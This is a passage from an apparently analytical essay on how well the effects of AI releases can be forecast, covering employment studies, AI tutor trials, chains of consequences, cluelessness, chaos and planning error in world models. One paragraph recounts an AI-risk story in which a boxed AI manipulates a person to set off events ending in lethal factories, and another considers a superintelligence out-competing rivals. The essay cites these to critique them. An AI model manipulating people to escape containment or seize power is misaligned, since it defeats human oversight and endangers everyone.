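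*The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford, is the best-known forecast about jobs in general, and it claims less than its reputation suggests. It estimated that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of computerisation. Frey and Osborne first worked with a group of machine learning researchers to judge whether 70 occupations could be automated, given enough data. They then trained a statistical model on these judgments, using nine measures of how much an occupation requires dexterity, creativity and social skill, and applied it to 702 occupations. "High risk" meant a probability above 70% that the occupation could be automated "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". Frey and Osborne said they were not estimating how many jobs would actually be automated.

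American payrolls grew from about 136 million jobs in 2013 to about 159 million in 2025. Many readers took the paper to predict a fall in total employment, but Frey and Osborne did not predict one. A fairer test is whether employment did worse in the occupations they considered risky. Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez of the OECD made a similar comparison in 2021 for 21 countries, using a risk measure that builds on Frey and Osborne's judgments. Between 2012 and 2019, employment grew by 6% in high-risk occupations and 18% in low-risk ones, so the ranking had some predictive value. It was less accurate for later AI technology. Frey and Osborne gave developers of application software a 4% chance of being automatable, but programming is now among the tasks that AI does best.

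Forecasts about elections were vaguer. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. It warned that AI-made content could disrupt elections in which nearly three billion people would vote. At the end of that year, Meta said that AI-made content made up less than 1% of the political misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases of political AI content from elections worldwide and found no deceptive intent in half of them. For many of the rest, they judged that someone could have made equally misleading material cheaply without AI.

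The predicted surge in AI fakes did not arrive in 2024, but neither count measures whether fakes changed votes. Fact-checkers may miss the most convincing fakes, and the evidence covers only that year's tools. The World Economic Forum gave no probability and no threshold for "disruption", so nobody can score its forecast.

### The dispute over employment

AI may have affected particular workers even if it has not had a large effect on total employment. For *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford studied records from the largest American payroll company. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations had held steady or grown.

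Other researchers found almost no effect on the labor market. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. They found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, and could rule out average effects larger than about 1%. Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale and Brookings compared changes in the mix of American occupations in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release with those that followed the arrival of computers and the internet, and found no discernible disruption.

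These results can all be true. Suppose young workers in highly exposed occupations make up 2% of the workforce. A 13% fall in their employment would then lower total employment by only 0.26%, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. Researchers disagree mainly about what would have happened without AI. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic, so they might have cut junior hiring anyway. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap remains when they compare exposed and less exposed workers within the same firm. This comparison removes the effect of shocks that hit the whole firm, but not of shocks that hit only junior programmers.

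The median expert on the LEAP panel expects people with up to a year's experience to remain about as small a share of new hires at the largest technology companies as they are now, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Even if this forecast proves correct, it will not show whether AI or something else is keeping the share low, because it covers only the outcome and not its cause.

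### Three trials of AI tutors

Randomised trials avoid the problem of the missing comparison, and researchers reported several trials of AI tutors in 2026. The trials show how hard it is to predict even the immediate effect of a release. In June 2024 Sal Khan, founder of the teaching website Khan Academy, called AI tutoring the biggest positive transformation education has ever seen (Cardoso-Silva, 2026, *Do AI course tutors scaffold learning or smooth away the struggle?*). By April 2026 he was describing his own tutor, Khanmigo, as "a non-event" for many students.

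Effects in the table are in standard deviations. A gain of 0.26 would move a typical student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, and a loss of 0.37 would move them to about the 36th.

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | University of Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 in 12 secondary schools | Pupils below grade level in 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates with 30 instructors |
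| Length | 8 weeks | 2 school years | 1 semester |
| Who started the use | Teachers, during lessons | Pupils, during set practice time | Students, when they wished |
| Actual use | 15 hours on average | Median pupil wrote to the tutor on a third of practice days | About 15% of students ever used it |
| Outcome measured | Maths test | Maths test | Course grade |
| Effect | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 per school year | −0.37 in sections of the same course, −0.29 overall |

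The Sierra Leone trial tested Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini that asks students questions and seldom gives solutions. According to the technical report, *Teaching with Gemini*, teachers agreed to use it in half of their weekly maths lessons. Ghahramani (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, reports that 69% of students met the target for use and that stronger students gained most. He equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. This implies that students there normally gain only 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations in a year, so the comparison reflects slow progress in ordinary schooling as much as the tutor's effect. Google ran this trial of its own product, though it registered its plan in advance and worked with outside partners.

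The Tennessee pupils had a similar kind of tutor but mostly ignored it. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, randomly chose which grades in each school would use Khan Academy with Khanmigo during daily remedial sessions. Nearly all the pupils tried the tutor, but the median pupil wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The gains matched what earlier research on Khan Academy without AI would predict. In 14 of the 18 schools, the control classes used other maths software, which made the comparison tougher.

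The Maryland result is harder to explain. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that the university's provost asked the education researcher Jing Liu to test an AI assistant before offering it to all 40,000 students. Liu gave it to a randomly chosen half of the 30 instructors. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues found lower grades and a fall of 0.90 standard deviations in online participation, such as discussion posts and quizzes. They suggest that the assistant may have displaced other learning activities.

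In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, Bartanen (2026) objects that too few students used the assistant to plausibly explain the drop in grades. If the 15% who tried it accounted for the whole drop, their grades would have had to fall by an average of 0.37 ÷ 0.15, or about 2.5 standard deviations, enough to take a typical student to the bottom 1% of the class. About 40% of those users had only one session. Having the assistant might have changed how instructors taught or graded, which would affect non-users too. The drop could also be due to chance. If instructors' average grades normally differ by 0.4 standard deviations, the gap between two random groups of 15 instructors will typically be about 0.15, and the comparison within the same course used fewer instructors than that. Matching similar courses only reduces this noise. The estimate across all courses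 was only weakly significant.

The result also does not hold at other universities. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covers 7,200 students over three semesters. Students learned more when instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, but their engagement did not change.

A forecaster who knew exactly how well each model could explain fractions would therefore have missed most of what mattered, namely who started the conversation, what the other classes were doing and whether students wanted help. If a tutor affects only those who use it, then

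average effect = share of students who use it × average effect on users.

A tutor that raises users' scores by 0.26 standard deviations raises the average by only 0.04 if 15% of students use it.

Earlier results would have been of limited help to forecasters. In the research that Oreopoulos and Low review, maths software usually raised scores by 0.05 to 0.20 standard deviations, and human tutoring raised them by about 0.3. The Tennessee result fits the earlier software results, the Sierra Leone result is closer to those for human tutoring, and the Maryland result fits neither. Predicting the middle of the software range for all three trials would have given an average error of 0.23, the same as predicting no effect. Three trials with different outcome measures are too few to rank these baselines, but they show how wide a forecaster's range should have been.

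### Why there are so few scored forecasts

People seldom state predictions about AI's effects precisely enough to check. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had graded only five of its 11 forecasts, one of them as correct. This record is weak evidence about ordinary forecasters, because the ledger selects the "loudest" predictions and bold claims attract attention.

Organised forecasting projects are more careful, but most of their questions have been about AI's abilities, which are easier to measure. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examines 111 questions from a set commissioned in 2019, with lead times from six months to over six years. By mid-2023, 69 had clear answers, but they concerned progress in AI rather than its effects on society. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament does include a question on the share of people in rich countries who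 are working or looking for work, but it resolves in 2030. LEAP has a question on AI's overall impact on society by 2040.

Participants' accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of risks by 2100. Even an excellent short-term record is therefore no clear guide to whose long-range forecasts are better.

Systems also change faster than researchers can measure their effects. The Maryland trial took place in autumn 2025 with an assistant that ran on GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. By the time the results appeared in October 2026, much stronger models were in use. Khan Academy redesigned Khanmigo to start conversations itself, but schools received the full redesign only after the Tennessee trial had ended. A smaller change during that trial made the tutor open automatically, but had no detectable effect on how often pupils wrote to it. The trials'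 results could reflect obsolete products, or a reluctance among pupils to ask for help that predates those products. A new trial could settle which explanation is right, but its results would also arrive after the systems had changed.

### Whether slow institutions make effects easier to predict

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but think that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. In their example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so faster discovery alone will not bring cures at the same speed. They contrast this with the view that superintelligence will remove such obstacles.

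Evidence from radiology supports them, as do the Tennessee pupils who didn't use their tutor. Revenue is evidence against them. Even *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would be earning only $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Sales show that people are adopting AI quickly, but not how it affects them. Much of this use also bypasses institutions, since a student can use a chatbot at home long before a school has a policy on it.

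When adoption is slow, forecasters don't need to predict as far ahead. If a country introduces an AI tutor in a few districts each year, officials can measure its effect in the first districts before deciding about the rest, so each decision depends on a forecast of a year or two instead of ten. Forecasts of "no change" also stay accurate for longer, though this doesn't make them more skilful.

But a slow process can end suddenly. Suppose a rule prevents hospitals from using AI without a doctor's approval, and each year there is a 10% chance that the government will lift it. The chance that the government lifts it within five years is 41%. A forecaster who knows that figure still cannot say whether hospitals in five years will work much as they do today or very differently. In such a case, predicting the effects of AI requires predicting politics, and knowing what the systems can do helps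 little with that.

The delay also varies between fields. Ten years after Hinton's forecast, hospitals still want more radiologists, while programmers adopted AI within a few years of it becoming useful to them. Kapoor and colleagues do not say how long the delay will be in each field, which a forecaster would need to know to predict dates from their argument.

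## How uncertainty builds up along a chain of consequences

Forecasting the effect of an AI release means comparing two futures, only one of which will happen. In *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, the philosopher Hájek questions whether it makes sense to speak of the consequences of an action that nobody took. Forecasters can avoid this problem by comparing averages or probabilities, such as how often unemployment would rise in cases with the release and in similar cases without it.

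### Accurate outcome forecasts without knowledge of effects

Suppose some national outcome averages 50, other causes typically move it by 10 in either direction, and releasing an AI system raises it by 1. If half of all countries release the system, the release accounts for only about 0.25% of the variation between countries. A forecaster who understood every other cause but thought the release did nothing would still explain about 99.75% of the variation.

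A track record of this kind can fail to show even a mistake about the direction of the effect. Suppose two forecasters both start from the average of 50, but for countries that release the system, one forecasts 51 and the other 49. Their average squared errors will be 100 and 104. Single outcomes vary so much that it would take about 400 releases for this gap to reach twice its standard error.

A forecaster can miss a large relative increase in a small risk and still score almost as well as someone who knows the true risk. If a release raises the yearly risk of a banking crisis from 4% to 5%, a 25% increase, a forecaster who stays at 4% has an expected Brier score of 0.0476, where lower is better, compared with 0.0475 for one who forecasts 5%.

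An effect forecast can still be more accurate than the two outcome forecasts behind it. If each outcome forecast has a typical error of σ, and the two errors have a correlation of ρ, then

typical error of the effect forecast = σ × √(2(1 − ρ)).

Suppose a country's outcome has a standard deviation of 10 both with and without an AI release, and the two outcomes have a correlation of ρ. The standard deviation of the difference between them is then 1 if ρ is 0.995 and 14.1 if ρ is zero. The correlation is high when most events would happen in both futures. A recession that happens either way, for example, lowers both outcomes equally and doesn't change the difference. The longer the two futures develop separately, the fewer events they share, and the lower ρ becomes. If ρ reaches zero and the difference is normally distributed, a forecaster who knows that the average effect is +1 can give only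 a 53% chance that the country will end up better off than it would have been without the release.

Most forecasting research concerns what the world will look like, not the difference an action makes, as a researcher notes in the Manifund funding proposal *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*. The exceptions mostly involve predicting the results of experiments. *Forecasting Social Science* analyses 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. The average forecast was quite predictive of the measured effect, though forecasters tended to overestimate effects. In *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, Ahrenshop, Golden and colleagues also found that doctoral students, faculty and policy practitioners were too optimistic about one field trial. The researchers had told some of these forecasters that a pilot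 had found no effect.

People can therefore forecast some effects of a well-defined treatment over the length of a trial. To forecast effects much further ahead, they usually reason through a consequence chain, a sequence in which each effect depends on the one before.

### Multiplying the links

If a chain of consequences has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given that all the earlier ones happened, the whole chain has a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of happening.

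That 33% is not the effect of the decision, because the final event might also happen by another route. Suppose each step has an 80% chance of happening if the previous step happened and a 30% chance if it did not. After five links, the final event has a 61% chance with the decision and a 58% chance without it. The decision changes the probability by only three percentage points. In general,

effect on the final probability = (a₁ − b₁) × (a₂ − b₂) × … × (aₙ − bₙ),

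where a is the chance of a step if the previous one happened and b is its chance if the previous one did not. Anyone who writes out a plausible chain of events, as the language model does in the method of Sun and colleagues, has estimated the a's. The effect depends just as much on the b's, which such stories usually leave out.

Quantities such as test scores and wages need a different calculation. If each quantity has a correlation of 0.8 with the one before, the correlation between the first and last after five links is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. Squaring that correlation shows that the first quantity explains about 11% of the variation in the last.

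| Links | Chance that the whole chain happens | Change in the final event's probability | Variation explained in a linear chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50 points | 64% |
| 3 | 51% | 12.5 points | 26% |
| 5 | 33% | 3.1 points | 11% |
| 10 | 11% | 0.1 points | 1% |

The last two columns assume that each step depends only on the one before it and that the other influences on each step are independent of one another. The last column also assumes that the relationships are straight lines. Information theory gives a more general result, the data processing inequality, which needs only the assumption that the decision X affects the distant outcome Z entirely through some intermediate state Y. Then

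I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I is the amount of information that one quantity gives about another. The decision can tell a forecaster no more about the distant outcome than it does about the intermediate state, and no later calculation can restore what that state has lost. A more capable AI could estimate each link better. It could also gather facts about other causes, which would improve its outcome forecasts without making the decision any more influential.

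The average effect can be known even when the share of explained variation is small. In a linear chain, the average effect is the product of the strengths of the links, so a forecaster who knew every strength exactly would know the average effect of even a hundred-link chain. In practice, forecasters have to estimate the strengths, and the errors multiply. If five estimates are each typically off by 30%, and the errors are independent, the product is typically off by 73%. If a forecaster overestimates all five strengths by 20%, as might be expected given the general optimism about experiments, the product is about 2.5 times the true value.

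### From an AI tutor to wages

Suppose a ministry wants to know how giving every school an AI tutor will affect wages in fifteen years. A natural chain of consequences runs from the tutor to study habits, exam results, university entry and wages.

| Link | What researchers have measured | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor to study habits | Use and participation during trials of up to two school years | Habits after the trial ends |
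| Study habits to exam results | Little for AI tutors, since most trials go straight from the tutor to a test or grade | Exams taken years later |
| Exam results to university entry | Entry of students just above and below an admission threshold | What happens when everyone's results improve |
| University entry to wages | Earnings of those same students about a decade later | Wages in the labour market of the 2040s |

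The trials described earlier found effects on maths tests of between 0.06 and 0.26 standard deviations, and a fall in course grades at one university. The best evidence for the later links in the chain comes from studies unrelated to AI. Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff (2014) matched the school and tax records of more than a million American children and found that only about a quarter of the test-score gain from having a good teacher remained after three or four years. Seth Zimmerman (2014) studied Florida students whose grades were close to a university's admission threshold and found that admission raised their earnings by 22% about a decade after school.

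Suppose a tutor raises scores by 0.26 standard deviations and a quarter of this gain lasts until the final exams. If, for illustration, one standard deviation in exam results raises the chance of entering university by 15 percentage points, the tutor raises that chance by about one point and average wages by about 0.2%. With an initial gain of 0.08 standard deviations, the wage effect is 0.07%. If wages typically differ by 50% between people, a trial would need about a million people in each group to detect a 0.2% effect reliably.

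Even this small effect may disappear when the tutor reaches every school. The students in Zimmerman's study gained admission while the rest of the system stayed the same. If universities have a fixed number of places and everyone's results improve equally, admission thresholds rise and the same people get in, even though better results could greatly improve one student's chances if nobody else's results changed.

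The estimate from the chain could also be far too low. Chetty and colleagues found that a teacher who raised test scores by about 0.13 standard deviations in one year also raised pupils' earnings at age 28 by 1.3%, even though most of the test-score gain had faded. If a tutor's gains worked the same way, a gain of 0.26 standard deviations would raise wages by 2.6%, about twelve times the estimate from the chain. Good teachers may also teach persistence or confidence, which affect earnings independently of exam results. Nobody knows whether an AI tutor does the same, so the choice between these two calculations matters more than the precision of either.

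There is some evidence that estimates of long-term effects based on intermediate results tend to be too low. Economists often use the surrogate index, which predicts a treatment's long-term effect from its measured effects on earlier outcomes. It assumes that the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through those earlier ones. *Estimating long term treatment effects* compared such predictions with the effects measured later in nine long-running trials in poorer countries, and found that the predictions were biased downwards. This bias would be expected if the treatments also worked in ways that the early measurements missed.

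Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* uses the same kind of data to provide a rare measurement of how effect forecasts worsen with lead time. After correcting for the bias, it found that the remaining error grew roughly in a straight line between one and twenty years, though the data were too sparse to rule out a curve. The error grew much more slowly than a long chain with weak links would suggest. But these forecasts started from early effects measured in randomised trials, and a government has no such measurements before a release.

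### When chains converge

Multiplying the probabilities of the links in one chain can make an outcome look less predictable than it is, because other chains can lead to the same outcome. If a ministry rejects one company's AI tutor, schools may buy another, or pupils may use a general chatbot at home. A forecaster can then be confident that most pupils will be using AI in five years without knowing how it will come about. In the example with chances of 80% and 30%, the final event's probability approaches 60% as the chain gets longer, whatever the ministry does. The forecast therefore holds up even if the forecaster is wrong about the ministry's decision, and the decision has little effect on the final event.

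Feedback can shrink a disturbance or enlarge it. Suppose an AI release initially raises some quantity by 10 units. If 80% of the difference carries over each year, about 0.1 units remain after twenty years, and "no lasting effect" is an accurate forecast. If the difference instead grows by 10% a year, it reaches 67 units over the same period, but a forecaster who mistakes the growth rate for 5% will expect only 27. The least important effects, those that die out, are therefore the easiest to forecast far ahead.

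Averages are another exception, as the climate projections described earlier show. A steady influence can shift the average of many outcomes predictably even when each outcome is unpredictable. A tax on car fuel may work similarly, since it gives millions of drivers a constant reason to use less fuel. The effects of an AI release are more predictable if they come from a steady influence, such as a lower price for translation, than if they depend on which rival firm survives its first year.

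### Whether chaos limits a superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson (2023) of the research group AI Impacts argue that some links in a chain of consequences would be unpredictable for any forecaster. They consider an AI with unlimited computing power and memory that still has to obey the laws of physics. Even this AI could not measure a chaotic system perfectly, because quantum mechanics guarantees some error at the scale of atoms, so its forecasts would eventually fail, as weather forecasts do.

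Heninger (2023) uses pinball to illustrate how uncertainty builds up along a chain of events, where each bounce is a link. Each time the ball hits one of the round disks on the table, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown to the size of a disk. Measuring the ball's starting position five times more precisely therefore allows a forecaster to predict only one more bounce.

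In AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), Heninger and Johnson apply the point to a story they have heard in discussions of AI risk. An AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation. This sets off a sequence of events that no human could follow, ending with factories that kill everyone. They call such a plan ridiculous because somewhere along the chain it would pass through a system that nobody can predict. The human brain may be such a system, since small errors in an estimate of the state of chaotic networks of neurons typically grow large in under a second. But they acknowledge that it is unclear how much this affects behaviour, and that some human behaviour is plainly predictable.

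Statistics often remain predictable even when single events are not. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence might find patterns people have missed, but they add that in some systems the statistics also change chaotically. A forecaster might then be unable to rely even on a stable average. It is unknown whether societies behave this way, because it is hard to prove that a system with so many variables is chaotic.

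*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that if chaos made long plans impossible, human planners could not achieve as much as they do. A superintelligence would be little better than human planners only if people had already found nearly all the regularities in the world, and the paper argues that there is no good reason to assume they have. Chaotic systems can also become predictable when they are controlled. For example, a fast enough vibration holds a double pendulum upright. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* made the related point that an AI asked to solve a problem would choose a plan that did not depend on predicting unpredictable things.

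A stronger mind can also defeat its rivals with better odds alone, even if its forecasts are unreliable. If it has a 52% chance of winning each of 1,000 independent even-money bets, it has about an 89% chance of winning most of them. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in 2022 that people helped by narrower AI could compete with a superintelligence over long horizons, because long-term success depends more on rough rules of thumb than on detailed prediction. AI Impacts considers this unlikely. Chaos reduces the benefit of extra intelligence but doesn't eliminate it, and finding good rules of thumb also takes intelligence.

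These positions concern different questions and are largely compatible. A small forecasting advantage adds up for someone who can make many bets and survive losing some, but it does little to help a government predict what one national release will lead to. A forecaster who is right 52% of the time still has a 48% chance of being wrong about that release, even if every rival is less accurate.

### Whether unforeseeable effects cancel out

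Philosophers have asked what follows if nobody can foresee most of an action's effects. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit who raids a village in what is now southern Germany around 100 BC. On a whim, the bandit spares a pregnant woman, who becomes an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Lenman's argument applies beyond this example, because an action that changes who is born also changes everything those people and their descendants do. Its foreseeable effects may therefore be a tiny part of the total. Lenman concludes that people have no idea which actions have the best consequences overall, and considers this a serious problem for moral theories that judge actions by their consequences.

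Shiller, in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, replies that such effects may fade if many events are truly random. Placing the three of diamonds on top of a pack before a fair shuffle does not change the chance of drawing it afterwards. So many random events may have occurred in the generations after Richard that someone like Hitler was about as likely whatever Richard did. Shiller measures an action's influence by adding up how much it changes the probability of each possible outcome and dividing by two. By that measure, the five-link chain above has an influence of 0.03.

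Ignorance limits a forecaster in much the same way as true randomness, because the range of futures that seem possible is almost identical whichever choice is made. Making a choice is in this respect like shuffling a pack of cards, though the comparison fits small, ordinary actions better than large ones. Removing all the aces changes the odds however long anyone shuffles, and the national release of a widely used AI system could be a change of that kind.

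In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes an action's actual effects from the effects a person should expect. The actual effects do not cancel out. If an action has 10,000 independent later effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of good, their total will on average be about 80 units away from zero, and this distance grows with the square root of the number of effects. One small foreseeable benefit is therefore almost no guide to which choice will turn out better.

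Expected long-term effects can cancel exactly. Helping an old lady across the road could eventually lead to the birth of a dictator, but it is just as plausible that not helping her would, so only her safe crossing affects the comparison. Lenman rejects this reasoning because it gives possibilities equal probabilities when no evidence favours either. Applied without limits, that rule leads to contradictions. For example, if we know only that a book's cover is a single colour, the chance that it is red is one half if the options are "red" and "not red", but much lower if the options are a list of colours. Greaves replies that this refutes only the unlimited rule. Medical statistics also often start from equal probabilities, and few people would reject medicine for that reason.

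Greaves thinks the real difficulty, which she calls complex cluelessness, arises when there are good reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that gives out malaria bed nets, which save children's lives and so affect the size of the population for generations. There are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad, and they are not symmetrical, so they don't cancel out. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that the problem is worse than she believes.

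The AI tutor is a complex case by Greaves's test. It might give poor children the patient help that rich families buy, or it might weaken pupils' willingness to struggle with a problem alone. Each possibility has its own causes and evidence, so a forecaster cannot assume that they cancel out. One response Greaves explores is to keep a set of reasonable probabilities instead of a single one. If the expected benefit is positive under some of them and negative under others, one rule she considers would permit either choice, and the ministry would have to decide on other grounds.

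### How long a difference lasts

Even a predictable effect may not last. The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), models this with a constant yearly rate r of events that make an earlier action irrelevant. Such an event either undoes the result or brings about the same result for someone who never acted. The chance that the difference survives for t years is e^(−rt), so

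expected value = p × ∫ v(t) e^(−rt) dt,

where p is how much the action raises the chance of reaching some better state, and v(t) is how much better that state is in year t.

If v is constant and nothing else ends the benefit, the integral is v ÷ r. Suppose that in any year there is about a 20% chance that a new system or curriculum replaces the AI tutor, or that schools would have bought a similar tutor anyway. With r at 0.2, the decision is worth five years of benefit, however far ahead the ministry looks, and it has a 5% chance of still making a difference after fifteen years. The forecaster can work this out from an estimate of r without tracing the later consequences in detail, although r itself may be hard to predict.

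Tarsney uses the model to test longtermism, the view that people should choose their actions mainly for their effects on the far future. He compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on preventing human extinction would raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by 2 in 100 trillion, on a deliberately cautious estimate. He asks how small r must be after those thousand years for the research to be worth more.

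| Assumption about the far future | Highest yearly rate r | Average time the difference must last |
|---|---|---|
| People settle other star systems | 0.000135 | About 7,400 years |
| People stay in the solar system | 0.000000012 | About 83 million years |

The thresholds depend heavily on the other guesses. If the research is 5,000 times as effective and the solar system comes to hold 100 times as much value as today, the second threshold rises to 0.006, or about 170 years. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism survives if one simply maximises expected value, but may rest on minuscule probabilities of enormous benefits. We cannot check values of r this small against any forecasting record, and Tarsney knows of no dataset of forecasts that reach more than a century ahead.

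To Tarsney, lack of knowledge seems to limit people's influence on the far future more than lack of power does. Someone who knew the true probabilities of every action's results could write a book of instructions for key people and institutions, with enough new theorems and accurate predictions to persuade them to follow it. A superintelligence would come closer to knowing those probabilities than any human, but it would still fall short if Heninger and Johnson are right. It would do best to look for changes that are hard to undo and unlikely to happen anyway. Tarsney suggests that preventing extinction meets these conditions better than reforming institutions or values, because later generations can reverse a reform or make the same one themselves. Most effects of releasing an AI tutor are more like such a reform than like preventing extinction.

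## What short skill horizons mean for planning and safety

An AI system that chooses its own actions has to predict and compare the effects of the plans it might follow. Many such systems use a world model, which predicts the next state of their surroundings from the current state and an action. To look further ahead, the system feeds each prediction back into the model as if it were an observation, so errors in early predictions carry over into later ones.

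### How model error limits a plan

Suppose the model's probabilities for the next state are wrong by at most ε in total variation, which means that the predicted probability of any event is off by no more than ε. After two steps the probabilities can be off by 2ε, and after t steps by tε. If a plan earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, the expected reward at step t can also be off by up to tε. Over H steps, the estimate of the plan's total value can therefore be wrong by up to

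ε × (1 + 2 + … + H) = ε × H(H + 1) ÷ 2.

The limit grows roughly with the square of the plan's length, because a longer plan has more steps and each step is less certain than the one before.

| Steps in the plan | Highest possible value | Largest error if ε is 1% | ε that keeps the error within 10% of the highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.55 | 1.8% |
| 30 | 30 | 4.65 | 0.65% |
| 100 | 100 | 50.5 | 0.2% |
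| 1,000 | 1,000 | No useful limit | 0.02% |

With a hundred steps, the planner cannot be sure that a plan with an estimated value of 75 is better than one with an estimated value of 25. A tighter calculation, which caps the error in any probability at 100%, lowers the error bound from 50.5 to about 37, still too large to be useful. If each step is a month, a hundred steps cover just over eight years, and an error of 1% a month would be extremely small for a model of a society.

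These figures describe the worst case, in which every error pushes the estimate in the same direction. Errors often cancel, but a planner searches for the plan with the highest estimated value, so it favours plans whose value it overestimates. Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good and the estimates of their value have independent errors of about one point. The highest estimate will then be about 3.2 points too high. With a million plans the gap is 4.9 points, so a faster computer that considers more plans can produce a more exaggerated estimate.

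### Why a shorter look-ahead can work better

Planners have long used short horizons to save computation. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) showed that a short horizon can also produce better decisions when the model is estimated from limited data. The paper sets the horizon with a discount factor γ, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of γ^t. The horizon is about 1 ÷ (1 − γ) steps, so a γ of 0.99 means looking about 100 steps ahead.

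Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 small artificial worlds, each with ten states and two possible actions. A planner learned a model of each world from 5 to 50 short sequences of random actions. The researchers always scored its decisions with a discount factor, γ, of 0.99, so rewards far in the future counted. But the planner could score better by planning with a lower γ, which gives distant rewards less weight. The best γ for planning rose as the planner got more data.

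The explanation is overfitting, which means treating noise in the data as a real pattern. If the planner considers only immediate rewards, and there are no ties, just one policy (a choice of action for every state) can look best. As γ approaches 1, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies in a world of this size could look best, depending on the model's predictions. If the planner has little data, the model's errors then largely determine which of them it chooses. With a shorter horizon, the planner ignores some real future rewards, but model errors can lead it to fewer wrong policies.

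*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) separated the length of the task from the length of the predictions. Earlier methods often had a simulated robot practise whole tasks inside its learned world model. Janner and colleagues instead started many short simulations from states the robot had reached outside the model. After 300,000 steps outside the model, their method controlled a simulated four-legged robot as well as a leading method without a world model did after 3 million.

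For a one-legged hopping robot in a 1,000-step task, the best schedule lengthened the simulations from 1 step to 15, or about a tenth of a second of motion. Keeping them at one step preserved much of the benefit. Simulations of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but trained the robot less well, and those of 500 steps were too inaccurate to be useful. Taken literally, the first error bound for these short simulations implied that the model should not be used at all. Worst-case bounds show that long plans can fail badly, but they can greatly underestimate how far ahead a particular model is useful.

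Recent world models still accumulate errors. In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026), researchers planted a false fact in a model that predicts events in text. The false fact persisted when the model fed its predictions back into itself. Its influence faded in a version that used reasoning to predict the distant state without reusing earlier predictions, and that version was also more accurate at long range. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar gain from models that predict a whole sequence at once. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that several such methods help but none eliminates the accumulation of errors.

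Longer simulations are sometimes better. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) found that robots learned more from longer simulated sequences, within the range tested. This is probably because the robots were rewarded only for completing the task, and short sequences often ended before the task was complete. The best length therefore depends on how soon the model's errors grow and how far ahead the informative events are.

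Another remedy is to predict in larger steps. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes a system in which a high-level planner chooses intermediate goals and a low-level planner works out the movements. If a hundred steps become ten blocks of ten, and each block prediction is wrong by at most 1%, the maximum error falls from 50.5 to 5.5. But if the errors within a block add up to 10%, the maximum is 55, which is no improvement. Larger steps help only if the coarse outcome is easier to predict than the details, as with monthly average temperatures.

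### Acting, observing and planning again

Receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control, avoids much of the problem by replacing old predictions with new observations. The controller observes the current state and uses its model to find the best actions over a short window. It carries out only the first action or the first few, observes the result and plans again. The window moves forward with each round, so the controller never relies on a detailed prediction of what lies beyond it.

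Suppose a boat sails for 100 hours while an unknown current pushes it sideways at half a kilometre an hour. A navigator who holds the planned heading ends up 50 km off course, while one who checks the position every hour and steers back stays within about half a kilometre of the route. The second navigator reaches a distant port without knowing on the first day what the current will be on the fourth.

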